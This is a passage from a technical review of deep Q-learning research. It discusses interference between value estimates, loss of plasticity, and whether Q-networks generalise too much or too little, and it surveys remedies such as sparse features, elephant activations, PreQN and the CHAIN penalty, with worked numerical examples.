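The mathematics applies less directly to DQN because it describes an agent that adjusts its action probabilities using only its current behaviour. A DQN also learns from old transitions and random actions, which weaken the link between performance and learning. Bootstrapping may strengthen that link, because estimates improve faster where the targets are already accurate. The Memento results fit the theory's broad prediction that separate networks should remove a plateau, but they do not test its equations.

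### The copy's head start

The Memento experiment not only separated the networks but also started every one of the copy's episodes at the furthest point the first agent had reached. Suppose the route there contains ten hazards and the first agent survives each with probability 0.8. It then reaches that point in about 11 per cent of its episodes, so the copy gets about nine times as many attempts at the new material per episode. Doubling the first agent's training time only doubles its attempts.

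The copy is also closer to its rewards, so their value has to propagate back over fewer steps. Fedus and colleagues note the similarity to *Go-Explore*, a 2019 method that makes progress in hard exploration games by returning the agent to the boundary of what it has reached and exploring from there. That method does not rely on any claim about interference. The scoring may also favour the copy. If the copy keeps the points already scored, it cannot finish below its starting score in a game where points are never lost.

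An earlier workshop version of the work, *MEMENTO*, answers much of this objection with an experiment on Montezuma's Revenge. It divided the game into segments by score and gave each segment its own value function within a single agent that learned the whole game end to end. This agent learned better than the ordinary version. The researchers then trained a single network of the original size to reproduce what the separate value functions had learned, which showed that the original network could represent the better solution but had difficulty learning it. The evidence is from only one game, and separate value functions also give each segment weights that have not become less able to learn through training on other segments, which may also have helped.

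*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) also reports evidence of interference between rooms, in a different kind of agent. The agent first trained on Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onward, then on the whole game from the first room. Ordinary training in the early rooms damaged the skills it needed later. The best-performing agents had an extra loss term that kept their behaviour in the later rooms close to the pre-trained agent's. They pulled ahead after about 20 million steps, when they began to reach Room 7.

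Both groups of agents began with the same weights and from the same room, so neither had a head start. Preventing forgetting requires continued practice on states from the later rooms, which the extra term provides. The experiment shows that learning early rooms can damage behaviour in later ones, but because the agents used PPO rather than Q-learning, it does not show what happens to Q-values.

### Loss of plasticity as a rival explanation

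The first agent may also have stalled because its network lost plasticity. According to *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026), such a network often does worse on a new task than a randomly initialised one given the same training. In a single game, new situations and changing targets act as the new tasks. A separate network for the late game would then help because it learns better, whether or not the early estimates were damaged.

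Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how severe such a failure can be. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on a simulated four-legged robot. In one experiment, an agent collected 100 transitions, trained on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. It had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. In another, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. A new network that started with the failed agent's replay buffer quickly approached the best possible performance, which showed that the data were good enough but the old network could not learn from them.

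They call this tendency to overfit early experience the *primacy bias*. As a remedy, they periodically reset the network's last layers to random values but kept the replay buffer. On an Atari benchmark limited to 100,000 steps of experience, resetting the last layer of a DQN-based agent raised its average normalised score (leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs) from 0.38 to 0.48. The benefit grew with the number of updates per step, which matters for the comparison with Fedus and colleagues because DQN and Rainbow normally make only one update every four steps.

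#### Did the copies need new weights?

If plasticity loss were the explanation, a copy should learn better with random weights than with the original agent's weights. Fedus and colleagues tried both, and found that DQN copies did slightly better with random weights, while Rainbow copies did slightly better with the original agent's weights.

For Rainbow, this counts against plasticity loss as the main explanation. The copies in the main experiment inherited the original network, including any damage to its ability to learn, and still gained 25.0 per cent. For DQN, some loss of plasticity is plausible. But the old weights may carry useful features as well as damage, so nearly equal scores in the comparison could mean that neither mattered much or that the two roughly cancelled out.

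#### New weights without a new starting point

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found a way to give an agent fresh weights while it went on playing from the start of the game. Part-way through training, they froze the last two layers of a Double DQN and added two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised set. One copy trains and the other stays frozen, and the network's output becomes

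old layers (frozen) + new layers (training) − initial copy of the new layers (frozen)

When the change is made, the last two terms cancel, so every Q-value stays the same, as does the number of trainable weights. Any later improvement therefore probably comes from the new weights' greater ability to learn. Nikishin and colleagues describe this as their best interpretation, though, because plasticity is hard to measure directly.

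They tested this *plasticity injection* on 57 Atari games, training for 200 million frames in each. Scores improved consistently in 12 games and slightly in 18. The effect was negligible in 24 and negative in 3. In Phoenix, where the ordinary agent had stopped improving, injection doubled the final score. This gain fits plasticity loss and is hard to attribute to a better starting point, because injection did not provide one.

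The next table compares the results with the segment matrices for the four games discussed above.

| Game | Errors at other score levels after training on one | Effect of plasticity injection |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Usually fell | Negligible |
| Qbert | Usually fell | Negligible |
| Breakout | Often rose | Consistent improvement |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Often rose | Negligible |

In Pong and Qbert, neither interference nor plasticity loss seems to be a serious problem. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) trained DQN agents on 17 games and found no significant plasticity loss in these two, even with many updates per step. Its remedy for plasticity loss slightly lowered their scores. The Memento copies gained least in the games where segments help each other, which would favour interference as the explanation, but the networks also kept their ability to learn in those games, which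 weakens the argument.

Breakout shows signs of both problems. Montezuma's Revenge seems to show only interference, but the comparison is unfair because the injected agent was a Double DQN without an exploration bonus, and such agents score almost nothing in this game. The agent never reached the plateau at 6,600, so the result cannot show whether fresh weights would have raised the score beyond that point.

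Injection also revealed a plateau that probably has neither cause. In Assault, the agent stalled at about 2,800 points with or without new weights. Nikishin and colleagues found that enemies begin to appear from the sides at around that score. Until then, shooting left or right is useless, so the agent has learned to ignore those actions just before it needs them. They attribute the failure to exploration. A copy of the agent that started beyond 2,800 points would meet these enemies in every episode and might improve for that reason alone.

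#### When both problems occur together

Interference and plasticity loss are easier to tell apart when an agent leaves a task and comes back. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a Rainbow agent on five Atari games in rotation, with 20 million frames per visit. In most games the agent did much worse on each return, and sometimes it stopped improving. As with the Adam agent in the Two-Room gridworld, forgetting alone would not explain such poor relearning. Abbas and colleagues suspect that both interference and plasticity loss were present.

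Each time the agent returned to the game Alien, the network's weights changed less, although the loss remained large. The gradients had shrunk, and fewer hidden units were active. A ReLU unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, so a network with few active units has little ability to correct its errors. The same decline appeared when the agent rotated through ten variants of Breakout, but not when it rotated through variants of Freeway, where it recovered faster on each visit. The experiments required a lot of computation and used only five runs each, and Abbas and colleagues present them as demonstrations of what can go wrong.

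A reliable test of a network's plasticity would settle many of these cases, but researchers do not yet agree on one. Counting inactive units works for simple ReLU networks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a count based on gradients in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, and found that it can pick out the wrong units in newer designs. Another common indicator is the rank of the kernel matrix, which Tang and colleagues used to link plasticity loss with churn. Wang and colleagues prove that this rank can mislead by constructing a network whose kernel matrix has nearly full rank but which makes no progress on a particular task, because the errors lie in exactly the directions its features cannot produce.

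Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, report no consensus on what causes plasticity loss. They propose that its known symptoms share one source: the loss function becomes flat in most directions, which leaves gradient descent little slope to follow. *AltNet* (2025) does not address the cause and uses the agent's performance as a proxy for plasticity. That is reasonable for comparing remedies, but not for distinguishing plasticity loss from interference.

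The balance between the two may also depend on the task. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and plasticity loss was greatest early in training. But in the most difficult noisy settings, agents failed mainly because TD learning was unstable, not because they gradually lost plasticity.

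An experiment could directly compare plasticity loss and interference as causes of the Atari plateaus by testing all four combinations of old or new weights with either one network or a separate network for each segment. Every agent would play from the start of the game. The likely cause would be plasticity loss if new weights alone removed the plateau, and interference if separate networks removed it even with the old weights.

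## Do deep Q-networks generalise too much or too little?

Much of the evidence so far suggests that Q-networks generalise too much between states. Achiam and colleagues identified over-generalisation as one route to divergence, and Fedus and colleagues raised scores by giving the late part of a game its own network. But Bengio and colleagues (2020) concluded that TD learning pushes networks towards memorising their training states, much as a table would. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A table cannot suffer interference, so the two sets of findings seem to conflict.

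Part of the conflict is over the meaning of "interference". Lyle and colleagues use the word for any effect of an update on the predictions at other states, whether it helps or harms. When they report that TD learning weakens interference, they mean that its updates affect predictions at other states less. Those weaker effects can still be harmful.

### Evidence of too much sharing

In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) built a problem whose state is a number between 0 and 1 and whose reward equals the state. Each of two actions moves the state according to a random piecewise-linear function with ten kinks. The rules are simple, but the optimal value function is jagged because each further step of lookahead adds detail.

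A four-layer network trained on its own bootstrapped targets learned a value curve that was much too smooth. The curve was also too smooth when the same network was trained for 400 passes directly on the correct values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. Making the network three times deeper did not help, but training it for 2,000 passes did. Ordinary ReLU and tanh networks have large kernels between nearby states, so an update at one state also changes the estimates at its neighbours, and separating them takes many updates. A reinforcement learning agent rarely makes that many updates before its data and targets change.

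In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that sharing can also grow during training. They trained Q-networks on a fixed sample of 1 per cent of a DQN's past experience in two Atari games. They tracked the dot product between the last hidden layer's outputs at consecutive state-action pairs, which is the output layer's contribution to the kernel. Under Q-learning this product kept rising, even after the average Q-value settled. It stayed low when the network learned observed returns by regression, and also under *offline SARSA*, which bootstraps from the action that came next in the data. The rise therefore seems to require targets built from actions that the data do not contain.

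They explain this with a model of noisy gradient steps. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and in the simplest version of the model, noise moves the network towards settings that make this sum small:

Σ [k(x, x) − γk(x′, x)], over the transitions in the data

Here x is a trained state-action pair and x′ is the pair that follows it. Increasing k(x, x′) lowers the sum. If every x′ is also a trained pair, the k(x, x) terms limit this decrease, but nothing limits it when x′ is outside the data.

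### Classifiers and agents on the same images

To compare TD learning with supervised learning, Bengio and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The agent first sees only an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of a picture. At each step it either moves the window by 8 pixels, which uncovers more of the picture, or names one of ten classes. An episode ends with a correct answer or after 20 steps. The researchers trained Double DQN agents on this game and ordinary classifiers on the full pictures, using the same network designs and between 20 and 50,000 training images.

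Bengio and colleagues then compared the average kernel with the *generalisation gap*, the amount by which a network does worse on new images than on its training images. Classifiers with larger kernels had larger gaps, with a correlation above 0.9 across all runs. For the Q-learning agents, the overall correlation was negative but too weak to show a clear trend. It became strongly negative among agents trained on the same number of images, provided that number was large enough. Agents with small kernels had the largest gaps, which suggests that they had memorised their training images.

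Bootstrapping may not explain the whole contrast, because classifiers and Q-learning agents also use different losses. Two regression tasks, which involve no bootstrapping, gave mixed results. They resembled the agents when all runs were combined, but the classifiers at some training-set sizes.

A small gap can also mean that an agent did badly on both sets of images. Large kernels do not guarantee good learning, as the MsPacman agents with TD errors of mixed sign showed.

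### How far an update helps its neighbours

Bengio and colleagues also compared kinds of target in Atari games by tracking the TD loss up to 30 steps from an updated state. They averaged the results over ten runs each of MsPacman, Asterix and Seaquest. Some networks learned fixed targets, such as an expert agent's Q-values, from recordings of the expert's play. Others used Q-learning, either on the same recordings or while playing from scratch.

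With fixed targets, an update lowered the loss at neighbouring states, mainly those within ten steps. Under Q-learning this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. It was somewhat larger for agents that played from scratch than for agents that learned from recordings. The first group trained more, but that does not explain the difference, since their benefit was already about as large early in training.

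The change in loss depends on the signs of the TD errors as well as on the kernel, so this result does not imply that Q-learning made the kernel ten times smaller. A small average benefit can come from weak coupling, or from strong coupling between states whose errors conflict, which produces interference.

To vary the amount of bootstrapping, Bengio and colleagues used *TD(λ)*. Its target is a weighted average of targets that add up one, two, three or more real rewards before using an estimate, and the target with n rewards has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. In a long episode, the learner's own estimates therefore enter the target with a total weight of

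γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.99 at λ = 0, 0.91 at λ = 0.9, 0.50 at λ = 0.99 and zero at λ = 1.

On recorded MsPacman play, the cosine similarity between gradients at neighbouring states rose as λ approached 1. Updates with λ near 1 also improved the loss at neighbouring states more than Q-learning updates did. Bootstrapping therefore reduces how much an update at one state improves the loss at its neighbours. But the cosine between loss gradients changes sign when the two errors have opposite signs, so this experiment cannot separate a change in how the network couples states from errors that agree in sign more often.

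### Why TD learning fits differences first

Lyle and colleagues explain how bootstrapping could change the coupling, starting with a table of values and a fixed policy. Suppose that two states lead to each other, their true values are 12 and 8, and γ = 0.99. Each value is a shared level of 10 plus a contrast of +2 or −2.

*Monte Carlo* learning moves each estimate towards the return the agent actually collected, so the errors in the level and the contrast shrink at the same rate. TD learning corrects the level very slowly, because an error that both states share almost cancels out of the TD error. A contrast error of 2 gives a TD error of 3.98, because the next state's estimate is wrong in the opposite direction. With very small steps and estimates that start at zero, the two methods give these values:

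| Training time | Monte Carlo estimates | TD estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 7.6 and 5.1 | 1.8 and −1.6 |
| 100 | 12.0 and 8.0 | 8.3 and 4.3 |

At time 1, the TD estimates already show most of the contrast and almost none of the level.

For larger problems, Lyle and colleagues split the value function into the eigenvectors of the matrix of transition probabilities (assuming that the matrix allows this). The error in a component with eigenvalue μ shrinks as

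e^(−t(1 − γμ))

With γ = 0.99, the error in a component that is the same in every state (μ = 1) shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while the error in a component that flips sign at every step (μ = −1) shrinks at a rate of 1.99. TD learning therefore fits the non-smooth components, which change sharply from one state to the next, first.

A network's early targets therefore contain sharp differences between successive states and little of the overall pattern. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting these targets teaches the network to treat similar states separately, so later updates spread less. To test this, they trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a value function, and found that these networks interpolated badly between their training states.

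This cannot happen in the infinitely wide networks that St-Arnaud and colleagues analyse, whose kernel stays constant.

### Update rank in trained agents

Lyle and colleagues looked for the effect in real agents by sampling transitions from the replay buffer and making a separate trial update for each, always from the same weights. They recorded how much each update changed the highest Q-value at every sampled state. The *update rank* is the number of singular values of the matrix of these changes that exceed a tenth of the largest. Like the rank of the kernel matrix, it is full for a Q-table and falls to one when every update changes all the estimates in the same proportions.

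In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank began low and rose sharply over the first five million frames, until its update matrix resembled that of a tabular learner. The rank stayed low in agents trained without reward, whose targets have no sharp differences. The theory predicts this pattern.

They also compared value networks with networks trained by *policy gradients*, a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. They trained each agent on ten levels from ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. One algorithm, DAAC, uses separate networks for the policy and the value estimates. Its value network had a markedly higher update rank than the networks that received policy gradients, at least early in training. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers recorded signed changes for values but only the size of the change for policies.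 A matrix without negative entries tends to have one dominant singular value, which lowers the update rank.

Comparing two policy networks avoids that problem. PPO, as used here, computes its policy and values from a shared network, so TD errors also shape the features its policy uses. In several games, DAAC's policy network had a much lower update rank than PPO's early in training, which suggests that the TD errors caused the difference.

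Lyle and colleagues also trained new networks to reproduce the outputs of finished agents (*distillation*), so the new networks never had to fit the early targets. On Atari, these networks chose actions more consistently when the researchers added noise to the screens or blended two screens. In several ProcGen games, distilled copies of PPO agents scored better on unseen levels than the originals. This supports the idea that the training history causes some of the memorisation, although distillation also replaces shifting targets with fixed ones.

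### Do the studies measure the same thing?

The studies on the two sides differ in what they measured and on which data:

| Study | Quantity | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Kernel between nearby states, and fit to known values | One-dimensional toy problem | Large kernels, estimates too smooth |
| Kumar and colleagues | Feature dot product of consecutive pairs | Fixed Atari dataset | Keeps rising |
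| Bengio and colleagues | Average kernel | Masked images | Small kernel goes with a larger generalisation gap |
| Bengio and colleagues | Signed change in TD loss at neighbours | Three Atari games | Far smaller benefit than with fixed targets |
| Lyle and colleagues | Update rank | Replay buffer in Atari | Rises when rewards are frequent |
| Liu and colleagues | Net rise in squared TD error | Stored transitions in Cartpole and Acrobot | More in wider networks |

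A network can have a high update rank and still generalise strongly between a state and its successor, where the generalisation affects the target. Suppose that 100 states lie in a row, and that each has a kernel of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each immediate neighbour and 0 with every other state. If all the TD errors are equal, the update rank is 80 out of 100, so by this measure the network is much like a table. Yet every update moves the next state's estimate half as far as the trained one. For a state in the middle of the row, the off-diagonal kernels add up to 100 per cent of the diagonal entry, whereas the contraction condition by Achiam and colleagues allows only about 0.5 per cent when γ is 0.99.

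How much a network generalises also changes during training. Lyle and colleagues found that networks generalised strongly before training and less after a few million frames. A network that has lost plasticity may generalise too much again. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) examined three networks that had lost plasticity in different ways. The off-diagonal part of their kernel matrices was close to low rank, so an update moved many estimates together.

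Claims that deep Q-networks generalise too little are mostly about new images, new levels and altered screens, while claims that they generalise too much are about states the agent already visits or uses to compute its targets.

Lyle and colleagues show both problems in a simulation of 50 states arranged in a circle, with a reward at one of them and training on only 40. With a narrow kernel, learning was stable and fitted the trained states, but the estimates for the other ten stayed at zero. With a very wide kernel and γ = 0.99, TD learning diverged, while Monte Carlo learning remained stable and gave better estimates for the untrained states. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, describes this as a conflict between generalisation and stability.

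Differences in measurement do not explain every disagreement. Kumar and colleagues found growing similarity between consecutive pairs, while Lyle and colleagues found increasingly separate updates at states from the replay buffer. Their theories agree more closely than their measurements do. When Lyle and colleagues worked out the effect of finite step sizes, they too found a term that aligns the gradients of successive states, which they acknowledged seems at odds with table-like updates. In their account, the sharp early targets outweigh this term.

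The measurements may conflict because Kumar and colleagues' agents learned from a fixed dataset and could never try the actions that their targets overvalued. Another possible explanation is that a dot product also grows when the features get larger, without any change in how much the network separates two states. Tracking the ratio k(x′, x)/k(x, x) in the same network with and without new data would distinguish these explanations.

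### The conflict over network size

Bengio and colleagues found that larger networks had smaller average kernels when trained by TD learning, but larger average kernels when trained as classifiers. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that wider networks had more interference. These results are compatible because the kernel leaves out the TD errors and the optimiser, which both affect how much harm an update does.

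The optimiser alone could reverse the trend. When successive gradients agree, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, so the trained estimate changes by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For example, a small network might have 100 weights with gradient entries of 0.1, and a large one 10,000 weights with entries of 0.008. The kernel of the pair with itself falls from 1 to 0.64, but the sum of the entries rises from 10 to 80, so at the same learning rate Adam would move the estimate eight times as far in the larger network. Liu and colleagues used one Adam learning rate for every width, so their wider networks may simply have taken larger steps.

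Bengio and colleagues varied the width and depth of convolutional networks that processed images, while Liu and colleagues varied only the width of fully connected networks with a handful of inputs. Bengio and colleagues suggest that larger networks more often give similar states TD errors of opposite sign, which misaligns the loss gradients for those states. This would explain a fall in gradient alignment more directly than a fall in the kernel, which does not contain the errors. It is still an open question whether each update does more harm in larger Q-networks once each size has a suitable learning rate.

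Network size also affects the quality of the targets. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that when small networks were trained on large batches, TD error fell on the training data but rose on held-out data. Larger networks could use larger batches before this happened. To find the cause, the researchers trained a second, passive network only to fit the main Q-network's targets. Enlarging the main network reduced the passive network's held-out error much more than enlarging the passive network did. The small networks' targets generalised poorly, so a larger network can learn better even if each of its updates disturbs more estimates.

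## What happens when interference is deliberately reduced?

Deliberately reducing interference tests its effect on performance more directly than measuring how the two correlate. Ideally, researchers change only how far updates spread and check whether both measured interference and performance change, but in practice nearly every remedy also alters something else about the agent or its training.

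### Freezing sparse features

Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, separated feature learning from value learning. They trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 256 ReLU units on data from a policy that explored widely, then froze both layers. A new agent learned only the output weights, updating on each transition as it arrived. It used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value.

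With frozen hidden layers, the kernel between two states (for the same action) is the inner product of their 256 features, and it never changes. The researchers could therefore set the overlap in advance, by adding a penalty during pre-training that kept most units switched off for most inputs. As controls, they used no penalty, two standard penalties on the weights (L1 and L2), and dropout, which switches units off at random during training.

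The agent with sparse features did as well as tile coding in all four test tasks. With ordinary features, the agent improved and then got worse in Mountain Car, and learned nothing in a ball-catching game. None of the controls worked consistently. In Puddle World, a small navigation task, the researchers also counted how many units were active in both of two states, averaged over pairs of five widely spaced states:

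| Features | Units active in both states | Effective in Puddle World? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8.8 | Yes |
| Dropout | 31.2 | Yes |
| No penalty | 54.0 | No |
| L2 penalty | 111.5 | No |
| L1 penalty | 142.5 | No |

Dropout worked only in this task, where it happened to produce fairly sparse features. The estimates at the five states were also consistent with interference. They kept their correct order and settled near the true values with the two effective sets of features, but with the others they were far off and tended to fall together, as if an update that lowered one lowered them all.

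This is good evidence that overlap between features matters, because the hidden layers could not change while the agent learned. But the agent had neither replay nor a target network to limit the damage, so the benefit may be smaller for a DQN.

### Breaking up the input

A simpler way to reduce overlap is to change the network's input. Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of doing this in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*. One divides each input dimension into bins and replaces the number with a one-hot vector marking its bin. The other tile-codes the whole input. Both then feed the result to an ordinary network.

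The kernel formula for a network with one hidden layer shows why binning the inputs helps. One of its terms has a factor equal to the inner product of the two inputs, plus 1 if the hidden units have biases. In Mountain Car, the inputs are position (−1.2 to 0.6) and velocity (−0.07 to 0.07). With biases and unscaled inputs, this factor is 1.25 for the state (−0.5, 0.05) with itself, but 1.50 with the distant state (−1.0, −0.05). If the two states fall into different bins in both dimensions, binning changes these factors to 3 and 1.

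The experiments covered five learners, from plain gradient descent to a system with replay, Adam and a target network, and averaged 30 runs for each configuration. The new inputs never reduced performance and often made learning much faster and less sensitive to the step size.

When the task was to predict the value of a fixed policy in Mountain Car, the new inputs also lowered interference, measured by the change in Bellman error. Better exploration cannot explain this result, because the policy never changed, but easier fitting might explain part of it. Ghiassian and colleagues note that the value function in Mountain Car has sharp jumps, which a network fed raw numbers struggles to reproduce even without interference. The learner with replay and a target network already had low interference.

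### Hidden units that respond locally

Binning and tile coding need inputs with meaningful dimensions, and the number of tiles in a full tiling grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Fuzzy tiling activations* (Pan et al., 2021) apply the same idea inside the network. Each activation turns a single number into a list that is mostly zeros, and its sparsity can be adjusted.

Sparse outputs may not be enough, because the kernel also depends on the slopes of the hidden units. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, addressed both with a bell-shaped unit:

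output = h / (1 + |x/a|^d)

Here x is the unit's weighted input, h sets the height of the bell, a its width and d its steepness. With their values for the smaller tasks (h = 1, a = 0.2, d = 4), the output is 1 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = ±0.2 and 0.002 at x = ±1. The size of the slope is 5 at x = ±0.2 and 0.006 at x = ±1. As d grows without limit, the bell becomes a box of width 2a. They prove that in this limit, for a network with one hidden layer, the kernel between two states is exactly zero if every unit's weighted input differs by more than 2a between them.

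To test whether elephant units reduce forgetting, they trained DQN agents on four small tasks with replay buffers of 32 to 10,000 transitions. A smaller buffer replays fewer old transitions, which leaves more room for interference, so a remedy should help most there. They chose the best of eight learning rates for each setting and averaged ten runs. As the buffer shrank, agents with elephant units kept most of their performance, while agents with the five alternatives, including ReLU and fuzzy tiling activations, got much worse.

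Lan and colleagues also trained DQN and Rainbow on ten Atari games with a buffer of one million transitions, and elephant units again gave better scores. With elephant units, the cosines between the loss gradients of different samples stayed near zero throughout training, whereas some were clearly non-zero with ReLU. This shows weaker coupling between samples, but the reduction includes positive cosines, where an update on one sample helps another. With a large buffer, the scores may also have risen because elephant units fit the value function better.

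The best width differed between games. It was about 0.1 in Battlezone and about 1.2 in Qbert, where the larger width lets each unit respond to a wider range of inputs. Fedus and colleagues had found that training on one part of Qbert usually reduces errors in the others, so it makes sense that the agent needs more sharing there. Two games are too few to establish the pattern, and Lan and colleagues have no method for choosing the width without trying several.

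### Cancelling the overlap within a batch

*Preconditioned Q-Networks* (PreQN), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues based on their kernel analysis, leaves the overlap in place and corrects for it. For each batch, the program computes the kernel matrix K and solves

KZ = δ

for a list of corrected errors Z. It then uses Z in place of the TD errors. To first order, each estimate in the batch moves a fraction α of the way to its own target, as it would in a table.

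Suppose the batch contains pairs A and B from the worked example, whose errors are 1.0 and −0.6 and whose kernel is 0.8. The corrected errors are then 4.11 and −3.89. They are so large because the two gradients are similar, so the weights must move a long way to raise one estimate while lowering the other. The table compares the result with an ordinary update that adds up the contributions of A and B. Both updates use α = 0.5.

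| Pair | Target | Estimate before | After an ordinary update | After PreQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| B | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.32 | 1.33 |

The ordinary update makes B's estimate worse, while PreQN halves the error of both A and B. But PreQN moves the estimate for C, which was not in the batch, more than six times as far from the target. Cancelling interference inside the batch can therefore increase it elsewhere. PreQN's check on each step would not detect this, because it covers only the batch.

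PreQN also does not necessarily stop a target from moving further and further from its estimate. In the two-state example, training on state 1 alone gives a kernel matrix with a single entry, 1, so the corrected error equals the original and the weight still grows by 8 per cent per update.

On five simulated robot tasks, with seven runs each, PreQN performed about as well as TD3 and SAC, doing better on some tasks, such as Swimmer and Ant, and worse on others, such as Hopper. It used a single Q-function and plain gradient steps, without target networks. The networks in these runs had sine units. With ReLU units, PreQN did worse, mainly because it occasionally diverged, and Achiam and colleagues concluded that cancelling generalisation within a batch does not solve divergence in every case.

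The experiment also does not isolate the effect of interference. Achiam and colleagues proved that PreQN is equivalent to natural-gradient Q-learning when both use the same samples. Natural gradients, a general method for faster optimisation, rescale each step according to how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. PreQN may therefore have learned well because it is a better optimiser.

### Holding other estimates still

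A penalty on changes to other estimates is easier to add to an existing agent. Such penalties differ in which estimates they cover and what they compare those estimates with.

Pohlen and colleagues used a *temporal-consistency loss* in Ape-X DQfD, a 2018 Atari agent. As Achiam and colleagues describe it, this loss discourages an update from changing the Q-value at the next state, which supplies the target. If the penalty works perfectly, the target stays fixed and an update cannot start chasing its own target. Experiments that removed one component of the agent at a time suggested that the loss was critical to performance. But a higher score alone does not show whether the benefit came from steadier targets or from less damage to estimates in general.

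Such a penalty can also stop learning. In the two-state example, a single weight sets both estimates, so a penalty strong enough to keep the estimate for state 2 fixed would also prevent any correction at state 1. A larger network usually has other ways to fit state 1, but the penalty rules out any that change the estimate for state 2.

In 2023, Lan and colleagues proposed *value-based knowledge consolidation*, which adds a loss that keeps the current network's Q-values close to those of the target network. The target network then provides both the learning targets and a record of what the agent knew at the last refresh. They reported that forgetting occurs even within a single task and that a large replay buffer largely hides it. Consolidation can take over part of the buffer's role, but it preserves old mistakes as well as accurate values.

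#### The CHAIN penalty

CHAIN, the method that Tang and Berseth developed to weaken the chain effect, uses a much more recent record. Alongside the usual loss, it minimises

λ × average of (Q now − Q one update ago)², over a reference batch

CHAIN's penalty partly reverses the change that the last update caused. Ideally, it would cover the change that the next update will cause, but the weights after that update do not exist yet.

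The update for A alone, with step size 0.5, raised B's estimate from 2.3 to 2.7. With B as the reference batch and λ = 0.25, one step on the penalty lowers B to 2.6. The same step also lowers A from 1.5 to 1.42, losing part of the intended progress, and moves C from its correct value of 2.5 to 2.44. The penalty doesn't depend on targets, so it lowers B by the same 0.1 whether this repairs some of the damage (if B's target is 1.7) or undoes a quarter of an improvement (if the target is 3.5).

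Tang and Berseth tested CHAIN with DoubleDQN on MinAtar, with six runs per game. In Breakout, value churn and the share of states with a changed greedy action fell substantially. Scores rose faster and ended higher across the games, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. CHAIN's penalty needed a λ of 50 in Breakout and 100 in the other games, but a rule that automatically kept the penalty at a fixed proportion of the main loss did as well or better.

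In TD3 and SAC, which also train a policy network, the value penalty reduced value churn but improved scores only slightly. A penalty on the policy network's outputs often helped more. Tang and Berseth suggest that the slowly changing target networks in these algorithms already limit value churn, and that the policy matters more directly because it chooses the actions.

CHAIN was also applied to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The value penalty raised the average score of Implicit Q-learning in five of six maze tasks and lowered it in the other. The largest gain was from 54 to 72, but several differences were within the noise, and the ordinary agents' scores came from a published benchmark. Exploration cannot explain any improvement, because the agent collects no data. The chain effect cannot fully explain it either, because Implicit Q-learning trains its value networks without using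 the policy, so errors cannot circulate between the two in the usual way. The penalty may have acted as a general regulariser, which discourages large or abrupt changes of any kind.

#### Reducing churn over a sequence of tasks

In 2025, Tang and colleagues extended the method to agents that learn one task after another, under the name C-CHAIN. Their derivation shows that the penalty pushes the off-diagonal kernel entries towards zero and also makes the ordinary update effectively larger or smaller, depending on the signs of the kernel and the error. A change in step size can improve learning on its own, so the gains may come from that change rather than from reduced interference.

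The experiments used PPO, which does not learn Q-values. Each agent played five levels of a ProcGen game in turn, with two million steps per level. Summed over the 16 games, the average return was 55 for ordinary PPO and 102 with C-CHAIN. The next best method reached 77, and an agent whose weights were reset to random values at each level reached 71. Tang and colleagues conclude that C-CHAIN also limits plasticity loss within a level, whereas resetting between levels cannot. C-CHAIN may also have outperformed resetting because a reset discards skills that would have been useful in the next level.

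C-CHAIN cannot directly protect an agent's memory of earlier levels, because its reference batch comes from data that the current policy has just collected. The score also counts only the current level. The results are therefore evidence that reducing churn preserves the agent's ability to learn, but not that it helps the agent remember earlier levels.

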